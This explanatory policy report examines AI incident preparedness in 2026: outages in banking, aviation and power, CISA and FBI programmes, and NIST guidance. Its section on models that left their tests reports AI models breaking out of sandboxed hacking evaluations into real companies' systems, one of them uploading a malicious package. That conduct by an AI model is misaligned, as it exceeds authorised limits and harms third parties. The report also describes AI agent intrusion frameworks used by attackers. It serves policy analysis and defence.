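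In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government directly about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

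SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code's incident deadlines probably would not have required this disclosure, because nobody had been attacked, no model had escaped and nothing had broken. The companies had discovered something that could do great harm if misused, which is much closer to the forum's "capabilities of concern" than to an incident. The informal route also took the news to an agency with the expertise to judge it, whereas Cal OES or a financial regulator might have had to find someone who understood the mathematics first.

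The informal route is weak because both sides could decide for themselves what to do. A third developer with the same findings could have kept them quiet, and the NSA reportedly asked for a pause but did not get one. It is also not obvious that a pause would have been right. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. If Goldwasser is right, the banks and software makers that have to replace the weak methods need to hear about them soon, and the US government would have to decide how much to tell them.

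## Plans for AI-driven outages in banking, power, health and transport

AI can stop a service without anyone attacking it, most simply when a model's provider goes down. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models worked badly or not at all for hours. Companies that relied on them could only wait or switch to something else.

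An automated system can also keep running and repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after installing faulty software. That software wasn't AI, but a model that approves loans or dispatches ambulances could go wrong just as fast. Firms that use the same model also share its faults, so one bad update could block the same kind of payment at many banks at once.

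A rushed software fix can also cause an outage. AI helps attackers find and use software flaws sooner, so operators have less time to test a fix before installing it. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations must either patch "at machine speed" and risk breaking essential systems, or leave the flaws open to attackers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals.

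### What failed in November 2026

Three large US services failed within five days in November 2026. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, went down on 12 November for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle connections to its email service. The defect did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed, so a company could have lost access to its AI that day without any fault in the model.

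On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost stable use of 17 of its 22 en route control centres, which direct aircraft between airports. Departures stopped nationwide for more than four hours, the longest halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the FAA's network. The FAA suspected a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris was installing a router. Later that month, the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse.

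FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a contractor had accidentally triggered the failure while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The companies still disagree about who was at fault, but none of the accounts involves an attacker.

Online banking delays at JPMorgan Chase followed on Monday. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that the bank blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Customers of other banks also had trouble sending money to or from Chase, although those banks' own systems were working.

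Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the failures involved criminals, hackers or another state, and no information linking them to each other (Price and Cooper, 2026, *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*). Many people doubted this statement, partly because real attacks also took place that autumn.

Neither the companies nor the FAA named AI as a cause. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that updates pushed out too quickly cause "all these outages", but the published causes do little to support this. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect had been dormant since a July update, and the FAA's trouble came during a long-planned replacement of old lines. The outages are still a useful test of plans for AI failures because the people affected would need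 the same help whatever had failed.

### What the sector rules require

The general outage rules in these sectors were mostly written before companies relied on AI models, and they have no separate procedure for when a model becomes unavailable. Authorities have discussed AI in other documents, mainly ones about risk or product approval.

| Sector | Where authorities name AI | Who declares an emergency | Required fallback |
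|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | A 2023 report by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, lists AI as a vulnerability | Each bank activates its own plan | A continuity plan; the bank chooses the method |
| UK banks | A 2025 Bank of England study covers banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers | Each bank activates its own plan; the Treasury and regulators coordinate in a wider crisis | Whatever keeps disruption within a limit the bank has set |
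| EU banks | The AI Act covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection from its high-risk list | Each bank activates its own plan | Continuity plans, and a way to leave suppliers of critical functions |
| US electricity | A 2024 Department of Energy study includes accidental AI failures | The regional reliability coordinator | Backup control within two hours; planned power cuts if supply runs short |
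| US hospitals | Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers updates to AI medical devices | The hospital; the health secretary for a public health emergency | A plan to keep treating patients, and backup copies of records |
| US air traffic control | A 2024 FAA roadmap covers safety approval of AI | The FAA | Transfer of airspace to other facilities, or fewer flights |

### Banks and their technology suppliers

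Financial regulators have the most detailed rules on suppliers, and the EU's are the strictest. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their continuity plans and have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions. European regulators also directly supervise suppliers they designate as "critical", meaning those whose failure could disrupt the financial system. They can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and penalize those that refuse to cooperate, but these powers wouldn't restore service if a supplier's AI model failed.

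The regulators' first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None was primarily an AI model developer. A bank that used a model through a listed cloud would therefore have a supervised supplier for the underlying computers, while a bank that bought the same model directly from its developer might not.

British regulators require banks to identify their important services, such as payments, and set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, based on what customers and the financial system could tolerate. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible conditions. The limits apply whatever the cause, so a failure at an AI supplier doesn't excuse a bank that exceeds them.

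The Treasury can also designate critical suppliers, which must then report serious incidents and keep a playbook for incidents that affect the financial sector. Designating an AI company would produce a playbook from the people best able to repair its model. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and asked it to include major AI and cloud companies. The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures.

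The United States has no equivalent list. Regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. A rule that took effect in 2022 requires a bank to report a serious computer incident, whether or not an attacker caused it, within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. A company providing one of those services must also warn its bank customers as soon as possible if it expects a serious disruption of four hours or more. Whether an AI developer has this duty depends on what it does for the bank, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that selling access to a general-purpose model isn't one of the covered services.

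The Chase outage was a fairly easy case for all three systems. The fault was in one bank, whose staff could reach the hardware, and Chase said processing was back to normal later on Monday. Its spokesman could truthfully call the outage "not a systemic issue". If a shared model had failed, dozens of banks would have been waiting for one supplier, and they could not have used their own continuity plans to settle which bank the supplier should help first.

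### A bank loses its fraud model for two days

Suppose a New York bank with subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt handles three million payments a day. An AI model run by an outside company screens each one for fraud. The model holds about 3,000 payments a day for review by 60 staff, who can each check 50 a day. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, the company installs a faulty update, and the model stops working until 9 a.m. on Thursday.

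The sensible fallback is an older set of rules that holds a payment if, say, it is large and goes to a new recipient. If the bank let every payment through, criminals would soon notice, and if it stopped them all, customers couldn't pay rent or wages. The rules are less accurate than the model, so suppose they hold 15,000 payments a day while staff can still check only 3,000. The backlog then grows by 12,000 a day and reaches 24,000 by Thursday morning.

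The backlog remains when the model comes back. The model again holds 3,000 payments a day, and if overtime lets the staff check 4,500, they can clear only 1,500 old cases a day. They would need 16 days to recover from a two-day outage. If the bank raised the amount that triggers a check so that the rules held only 6,000 payments a day, the backlog would reach 6,000 and clear in four days, but more small frauds would get through. Somebody senior has to decide on that trade-off, which is much easier to do before the outage, using last year's fraud figures.

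The answer also differs by country. In the euro area an instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds, too fast for a person to check, so the Frankfurt subsidiary has to either send it or refuse it. In London the bank can delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but losing a model doesn't give it those grounds. British banks must also reimburse most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 each, so a fallback that lets too many scam payments through could be expensive.

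The Frankfurt subsidiary would have to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and by Wednesday morning at the latest, 24 hours after learning of it. If the New York bank determined at noon on Tuesday that the disruption was serious enough, it would have 36 hours, until the end of Wednesday, to notify its regulator. The London subsidiary should tell its regulators promptly rather than within a fixed number of hours.

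The most useful thing these regulators can do is find out who else has lost the model, because none of them can repair it or declare an emergency that would bring it back sooner. European regulators could search the contract registers for the supplier's name and warn other banks that afternoon. If ten large banks were affected, the Treasury departments and central banks would probably start coordinating, and they might have to ask the supplier to restore payment screening before its less urgent services.

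A second model would help only if it didn't fail at the same time as the first. Two models from different developers may run in the same cloud, so one outage could stop both. A spare that the bank hasn't tested on its own payments might also hold the wrong payments. For an hour each month, the bank could run the old rules and the spare model on real payments, without acting on the results, and count how many payments each would have held. It could then estimate the backlog it would face if it had to switch to either one.

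### Electricity, hospitals and air traffic

Power companies have the firmest fallback in the table. Under mandatory US standards, an operator that loses its control centre must have backup functions running within two hours. If supply runs short, the regional reliability coordinator declares one of three levels of energy emergency, and at the highest level operators cut power to some customers to prevent a wider blackout. These steps don't depend on the cause of the shortage, so they would also apply if an AI forecast wrongly predicted a mild evening and too few plants were running.

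The energy secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, whatever the cause. The president has stronger powers in a "grid security emergency", but the law limits that term to malicious acts, physical attacks and disturbances such as solar storms, so an AI failure wouldn't qualify. In the first hours, officials might not know whether a failure was an attack, so they could be unsure whether the president had these powers.

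AI can also disturb the grid through the electricity demand of data centres. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia led dozens of data centres to switch to their own backup supplies at almost the same moment, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring it back down. The data centres had protected themselves as their owners intended, which shows that one company's backup plan can cause an emergency for another.

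US hospitals that take Medicare patients must have an all-hazards plan, and those with inpatients must test it twice a year. The hazards include equipment failure and interrupted communications, so they cover the loss of an AI system without naming it. Federal rules on medical data separately require backup copies and a plan for operating during an emergency. When their systems fail, hospitals usually switch to paper.

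Hospitals can keep records on paper for a few days, but if a model that spots early signs of disease fails, staff have to do its work themselves, and they may be out of practice. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. It is still a good reason for hospitals to have staff work without AI regularly, so that they keep the skills they need when the system fails.

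Under the FDA's guidance, makers of AI devices can describe planned updates in advance and explain how they will test them, which should prevent some bad updates. Hospitals still have to decide what radiologists will do if a bad update gets through.

In aviation, each FAA control facility has a contingency plan, and the most serious condition, "ATC Zero", means the facility can't safely provide its service. Other facilities then take over its airspace, or the FAA reduces traffic. This works well for a fire in one building. On 13 November, however, 17 of the 22 centres were unstable at once, so few neighbouring centres could help, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a stop to departures everywhere. A shared AI model for managing traffic could also fail at many centres at once.

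The stop kept people safe, which is the main purpose of a fallback, but it was very disruptive. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it said the stop had not directly caused all of them. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked the two suspect sites, and Duffy complained that the contractor had taken too long to find them. If he is right, better monitoring would have shortened the stop more than any new rule about who could declare one. Hanson adds that the FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers and stopped installing new ones.

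### CI Fortify and running cut off

CISA's CI Fortify initiative of May 2026 prepares operators for a crisis in which suppliers and outside networks are unreliable. Its two parts are isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting vital equipment from other networks while continuing to provide the service. On its CI Fortify page, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA asks for plans that allow safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". Recovery means documenting how systems work, keeping backups and practising how to replace a system or run it by hand.

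The programme focuses on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In late July CISA and other agencies issued a more detailed guide, led by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. Under the guide, an operator first identifies the few systems it needs to keep the service going and the customers that matter most, such as hospitals or military bases. It then groups its networks by importance, maps every connection to the vital networks, adds points where staff can cut those connections, and tests the plan.

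Operators can cut themselves off in stages. In the guide's example, an imaginary electricity company does so in this order:

1. It blocks access to its control systems by people working remotely.
2. It blocks remote access from inside its own buildings.
3. It cuts every link between the control systems and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
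5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The operator decides in advance what will trigger each stage, so nobody in Washington has to declare an emergency first. This is a practical way to set activation thresholds, because the engineers who set the trigger also know the consequences of each cut. The guide also tells operators to keep a printed copy of the plan in case they can't open the electronic one.

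CISA designed CI Fortify against hostile states, but the plan would also prepare operators for losing an AI supplier. A water company that uses a model in another company's cloud will lose access to the model as soon as it isolates its plant. If it can treat water for a month without the model, it can also cope with a bad update from the developer. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA tells operators the same planning helps with communications outages and routine system failures.

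The guide doesn't list AI separately among the connections to map, though a hosted model would come under cloud services. A company could easily miss a hosted model that a supplier had built into another product. Some software also stops working when it can't contact its maker's licensing server, and the law firm Crowell advises operators to look for recovery steps that depend on such a server. A model running on the company's own computers might avoid both problems, but outsiders couldn't easily update it or correct its mistakes during a long isolation.

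Isolation also has drawbacks. Staff have to do by hand what computers did, neighbouring utilities lose automatic data, and the isolated systems miss security updates. Isolation eases Payton's choice between fast patches and exposed systems, because equipment that attackers can't reach can wait for a properly tested fix. But when operators reconnect the equipment, they have to catch up on everything it missed.

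Isolation suits a water plant much better than a bank, because a plant can pump water with its outside lines cut, while a bank that disconnects from other banks can't make most payments. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that operators whose core work depends on the internet may be unable to isolate fully, and asks them to strengthen the boundary around their vital systems and practise rebuilding them quickly. Recovery also needs care. EconoTimes reported that, in the same week as the Chase outage, a problem in the disaster-recovery system of Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, left its live data inconsistent, and that the company took customers' systems offline while it investigated.

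CI Fortify is voluntary, as ComplexDiscovery notes, so its effect depends on how much help CISA can give. The agency has begun assessing how well particular operators could run in isolation, starting with sites the military relies on, according to Red Sky Alliance. Its ten regional offices must do much of this work. CISA had approval to hire 329 people after its earlier staff losses. Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA is also withdrawing some services for infrastructure operators. As a result, a small water company may receive the guide without a visit from CISA staff.

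CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 promises more guidance on dependence on outside suppliers but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Operators don't have to wait for that guidance. After the November outages, an alliance of infrastructure companies urged chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). For AI, a simple first test would be to switch the model off during a quiet period and see who reports problems.

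## How the plans met the AI incidents of 2026

AI was central to two other kinds of incident in 2026. In the summer, the public learned that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered real organisations' computers during tests. By November, attackers were using AI agents to break into federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. Until then, officials had tested their plans for AI incidents mostly in exercises, where the organisers decide when the emergency begins.

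### Models that left their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Developers run such tests partly to decide which safeguards a new model needs. The model tries to break into a practice target inside a sandbox, a closed set of computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, a site from which programmers download ready-made code.

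Anthropic also faulted the models, judging their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and responders can trace an agent much more easily when it doesn't hide. British government testers reported a separate case that Anthropic did not include in the four.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google made a similar admission the next month, and The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

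The publication dates are a poor measure of the response. It matters more when somebody noticed that the model was outside the test, when the victim found out and when a government found out. A developer that phoned the victim within an hour would have responded well even if it told the public a month later, and a prompt public statement would not make up for failing to call the victim.

These break-ins fit the 2016 US definition of a cyber incident, which doesn't depend on who or what causes it. The FBI and CISA could have helped American victims without activating a plan. Agencies were required to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG) only for a significant incident at one of the most important operators, and an incident that ended with a few changed passwords would hardly count as significant. So if agencies handled these cases quietly and activated no plan, they were probably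 following the rules.

The malicious package is a better argument for a wider response. A company that finds an intruder can search its own network, but a package in a public repository can reach anyone who downloads it, and somebody has to find and warn those people. CISA's 2025 playbook describes that kind of work, but it defines an incident mainly by harm to an AI system, and in this case the AI system caused the harm.

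Officials could also have looked at the break-ins together, since the 2016 directive lets them treat a group of related incidents as one. These had no common attacker, but they may have been related through the way companies run tests. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, attributed the incidents partly to companies deliberately lowering their technical guardrails during testing. If METR is right, the most useful federal step after the first disclosure would have been to ask every frontier developer to check its test networks that week. The directive has no such step, and CISA cannot make a developer comply.

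Federal guidance written for this kind of incident came only in October, so responders had to work from older documents during the summer. That October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices, which Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### An intrusion without a suspect

The FBI could lead the response to an incident like the test incidents and have nobody to charge. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI cites the 2016 directive as the basis for leading the threat response, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as the basis for investigating break-ins. The directive covers a break-in by a model that nobody told to leave its test, but the act may not, because a person is criminally liable only if they intended to access a computer without permission. Johnson reports that in many of the 2026 cases, no human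 had asked the agent to break the law or hack into anything.

Two House subcommittees discussed the law at the Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) hearing on 2 December. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that wants regulators to use existing law more fully, said the incidents came from human decisions because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the passwords and supervised the tests. He said the law could require those people to take reasonable care. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat who wants new rules, made a similar point, saying that companies could not call their models "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems.

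Senator Josh Hawley had suggested earlier in the year that Congress make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would give companies a strong reason to secure their tests. It could also slow the response, because an engineer who might face prosecution has good reason to consult a lawyer before warning the victim. Congress could reduce this risk by counting a quick warning to the victim in the developer's favour.

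Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, objected that a regulation might take two or three years to write and be out of date by the time it took effect. That objection is reasonable for technical rules about sandboxes but much less persuasive against a duty to tell the victim, which would make just as much sense for the models of 2029. Johnson reports that the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in November, would require developers to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety and security.

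### The alert of 30 November

CISA uses the term *agentic offensive frameworks* for toolkits that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. The best known in late 2026 was ARTEX. The FBI classed it as a tool for penetration testing, in which testers who have the owner's permission attack a network to find its weaknesses, but attackers used it without permission.

Anthropic had detected a similar attack in September 2025, when a Chinese state-backed group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations at once. AI agents carried out roughly 80 to 90% of that operation. By November 2026, such attacks had prompted a national alert from CISA. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX and four other frameworks, and reports that the agency had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving them. The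 victims were federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

CISA's alert is good evidence that one part of the 2016 plan was working, since CISA's main job under the plan is to help victims. It is weak evidence about the response at higher levels, including whether senior officials treated the attacks as a significant cyber incident. The alert gives no severity rating and doesn't mention a Cyber UCG, but CISA wrote it for network defenders and would have had little reason to include either.

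*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the frameworks had affected. It lists reported incidents at the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but these should not all be counted as AI-enabled attacks. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) lists breaches linked to ARTEX at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT exam.

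On 6 November Microsoft warned of a Cambodia-based group that was using ARTEX against financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia. The FBI warned in mid-November that several groups had used the tool since at least August. CISA's alert followed about two weeks later. Harry Thomas of Frenos, a security company, told Zurier that the government was late and that when the FBI has seen an attack at three companies, a fourth should hear about it.

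The dates give Thomas some support, since up to three months passed between the first known attacks and the FBI's public warning. But the FBI may have discovered the August attacks only by looking back from later ones, and it can warn likely victims privately before it publishes anything. Judging whether the government was slow would require knowing when it first connected two of the attacks.

### What changes at machine speed

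Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, said that attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Privileged access gives attackers an administrator's rights to read or change almost anything on a network. The FBI did not say how often attackers had been that fast, so planners should treat three hours as possible but not assume it is typical.

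Most of the preventive advice hasn't changed, although the frameworks let attackers try more routes into each organisation. CISA tells organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, use login methods that deceptive emails can't defeat, give each account only the permissions it needs and divide networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that Jason Bilnoski, an FBI cyber official, said the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months.

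Organisations have to carry out some of these old measures faster. Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, said that organisations could no longer install updates once a quarter and should install them continuously, starting with the greatest risks. The larger change is in who makes decisions during an attack. CISA asks organisations to designate people in advance who can take "preapproved and tested containment actions".

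Suppose AI agents get into a county government's tax-payment website at 1 a.m. on a Saturday. At 1.40 a monitoring system flags a burst of activity. The analyst on call wants to take the website offline, but the county's plan requires the treasurer's approval because a payment deadline falls on Monday. The agents gain administrator rights at 3.50 and control the network for more than two and a half hours before the treasurer wakes up at 6.30. If the treasurer had given approval in advance, the analyst could have disconnected the website at 1.45 and stopped the agents.

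If the alarm had been false, residents would have lost access to a website for part of a night, and the county could have extended the deadline. Advance approval works well for steps like this, which do little harm and are easy to reverse. The county would still need to test the step, because the sheriff's dispatchers might, for example, log in through the same server.

The choice is harder where disconnecting a system can hurt people. Thomas pointed out that whoever gets a 2 a.m. alert at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. A utility could decide this in advance with its engineers and write down which connections the night operator may cut on their own.

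CISA also gives responders new possible signs of AI agents to look for. These include sudden bursts of activity, security tools that have stopped working, and unusual outgoing traffic, since the frameworks may contact outside services while exploiting a flaw or stealing data. CISA advises organisations to send their logs to a separate, protected system so that an intruder can't alter them, and to practise copying disks and memory quickly. In the county's case, an analyst who had practised could save the website's memory before disconnecting it, and might learn from it where the agents had gone next.

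CISA wants organisations to rehearse for four kinds of incident: attacks through public-facing systems, hijacked accounts, misuse of the permissions that let programs exchange data, and exposed passwords or keys. All four are defined by how the intruder got in, so a responder can follow the right playbook before knowing whether AI was involved.

### Countershift

On the day of CISA's alert, the FBI launched Countershift, a campaign to help organisations prepare for faster attacks. It runs until 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 FBI field offices and experts from CISA and the NSA, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026). *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (Hale, 2026) lists six changes in the threat and the FBI's countermeasure for each.

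| What has changed | What the FBI advises |
|---|---|
| Attackers use automated tools to break in faster | Decide beforehand who can act in an emergency; after a warning, confirm that every affected system is protected; cut off hijacked accounts |
| Attackers steal the passwords and keys that programs use | Know what each key can reach and how to disable it |
| Attackers hide malicious code in trusted companies' updates | Check updates before installing them; be ready to remove a bad one quickly |
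| Organisations connect AI tools to their data faster than they secure them | Use AI for defence, but limit what it can do and have a person approve important decisions |
| Attackers pose as job applicants, staff or suppliers, increasingly with AI's help | Confirm who people are before giving them access |
| An attack or outage can disable the systems needed for recovery | Plan how to keep essential services running; check that systems are safe before restarting them |

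Countershift is more a checklist for preparation than a playbook for use during an attack. Its advice on updates complements Ferranti's, because an organisation that installs updates continuously will eventually install a bad one. Its advice on keys would also help in a control incident. If a company's own agent starts using a key it should not have, staff who know how to disable the key can stop the agent without first working out why.

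Two of the countermeasures are in tension. The FBI wants organisations to defend themselves at machine speed, but also to have a person approve important decisions. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the December hearing that there was too much data, moving too fast, for humans alone to react in time. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, he wanted security teams to use AI that detects and contains attacks autonomously.

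An organisation can follow both pieces of advice if it settles beforehand which decisions count as important. The county might let software lock a single employee's account at any hour but require a person to decide whether to take the tax website offline. It would also have to limit the software's permissions, since a defensive agent that can lock every account could do as much damage by mistake as an intruder could on purpose.

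The advice only works if someone is on duty to follow it. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, told Zurier that small operators such as rural hospitals can have very few IT staff and no one on watch at night. He and Thomas want the federal government to fund regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Shared monitoring would help more than another checklist, because one analyst watching thirty utilities could also notice that three of them had the same intruder.

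The government has done less to speed up its own response. The FBI's September strategy promises AI tools to help decide which victims to notify first, and a coordinator for industrial control systems in every field office, according to Starks. These measures could shorten the wait for Thomas's fourth company. But they depend on the first three companies reporting the attack, and Sanders notes that many victims don't contact the FBI until the attack is over. Leatherman asked anyone who suspects an intrusion to contact their local field office or report it online, so that the bureau can warn others sooner.

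### Who was in charge

The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still formally had the roles that the 2016 directive gave them. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). This made the head of the office that supplies intelligence in a cyber emergency the most prominent official for AI. Announcing a task force does not by itself change a presidential directive, so a county under attack would still look to the FBI and CISA for help.

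Geller reported that the task force had taken on the job of ensuring that the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, and found CISA missing from public discussions of that work. CISA's staff may have advised the task force in private, but infrastructure companies have to decide whom to call based on public information, which gave them little reason to think that CISA spoke for the White House.

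CISA also lacked a permanent director. Nick Andersen was acting director in August, when Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the staff losses had affected CISA's ability to respond (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In November the president's nominee for director, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided senators' questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

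CISA's November guidance to staff on briefing senior officials uses terms from military and intelligence planning, according to DiMolfetta. Military commanders often list in advance the facts that staff must report to them immediately, and a similar list would help CISA in an attack that lasts three hours. An analyst who saw the same intruder at a third utility would know whether to wake a senior official. Such guidance can speed up decisions within CISA, but it can't give the agency authority over the FBI or the task force.

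The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) followed late on 25 November, Washington time. It announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to modernise federal systems, strengthen defences and protect infrastructure. Modern systems would be harder to break into, but the phrase "whole-of-government" does not specify which official decides when two agencies disagree. The 2016 directive sends such disagreements to a White House committee.

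By the end of the month, the FBI was the most visible agency. Countershift is an FBI campaign in which CISA takes part, although much of its advice is about protecting and restoring systems, which the 2016 plan treats as CISA's work. The overlap does victims little harm as long as each agency passes reports to the other, but it could cause trouble if each assumed the other was helping the county rebuild its network.

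### What the government doesn't know

At the 2 December hearing, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology used three recent cyber incidents and one outage to illustrate the country's problems. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) called on Congress to "shore up our institutions". According to White, Leiserson also testified that without the pending federal reporting rule for infrastructure operators, companies might disclose incidents "in some soda straw way" instead of reporting them to the government.

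CISA refused to give Greig a number, though it presumably knows roughly how many federal agencies it has helped and could publish that figure. Nobody in government can publish a reliable figure for private companies, because many of them have no duty to report incidents to CISA. When CISA calls the incidents it has seen "numerous", it is referring only to victims that it found or that came forward.

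*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the heads of four financial regulators told another House committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system. It would be more useful to know how long it took to discover the breach, who had the authority to disconnect the system and whether they used it.

Congress has another chance to ask about readiness on 10 December, when the House Homeland Security Committee holds its *Not If, But When* hearing. The notice lists four witnesses from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, but none from the agencies that would run the response.

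## The US guidance of October 2026 for AI agents that act without instruction

NIST began work on AI incidents before the break-ins of summer 2026. NIST says more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part in its workshop on 14 May. The keynote speaker, Neil Thompson of MIT, wrote in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that AI creates new kinds of incident and changes the frequency and scale of familiar ones, such as fraud and system failures.

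The morning sessions covered attacks on AI, misuse of AI, and AI malfunctions. In the afternoon, an hour-long panel discussed who is responsible for what in an incident involving an AI agent. The panellists listed on NIST's agenda include Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer.

NIST first published SP 800-61, its general guideline on incident response, in 2004. The third revision, which NIST (2025) finalised about a year before the workshop, treats incident response as part of everyday cyber risk management. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), which also spoke at the workshop, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't deal adequately with AI. Responders can't observe why an AI system made a decision, and they may be unable to control it when it behaves abnormally. If they can't tell how far the problem extends, they may switch off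 much more than they need to.

NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. It planned to update SP 800-61 and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also listed work on monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

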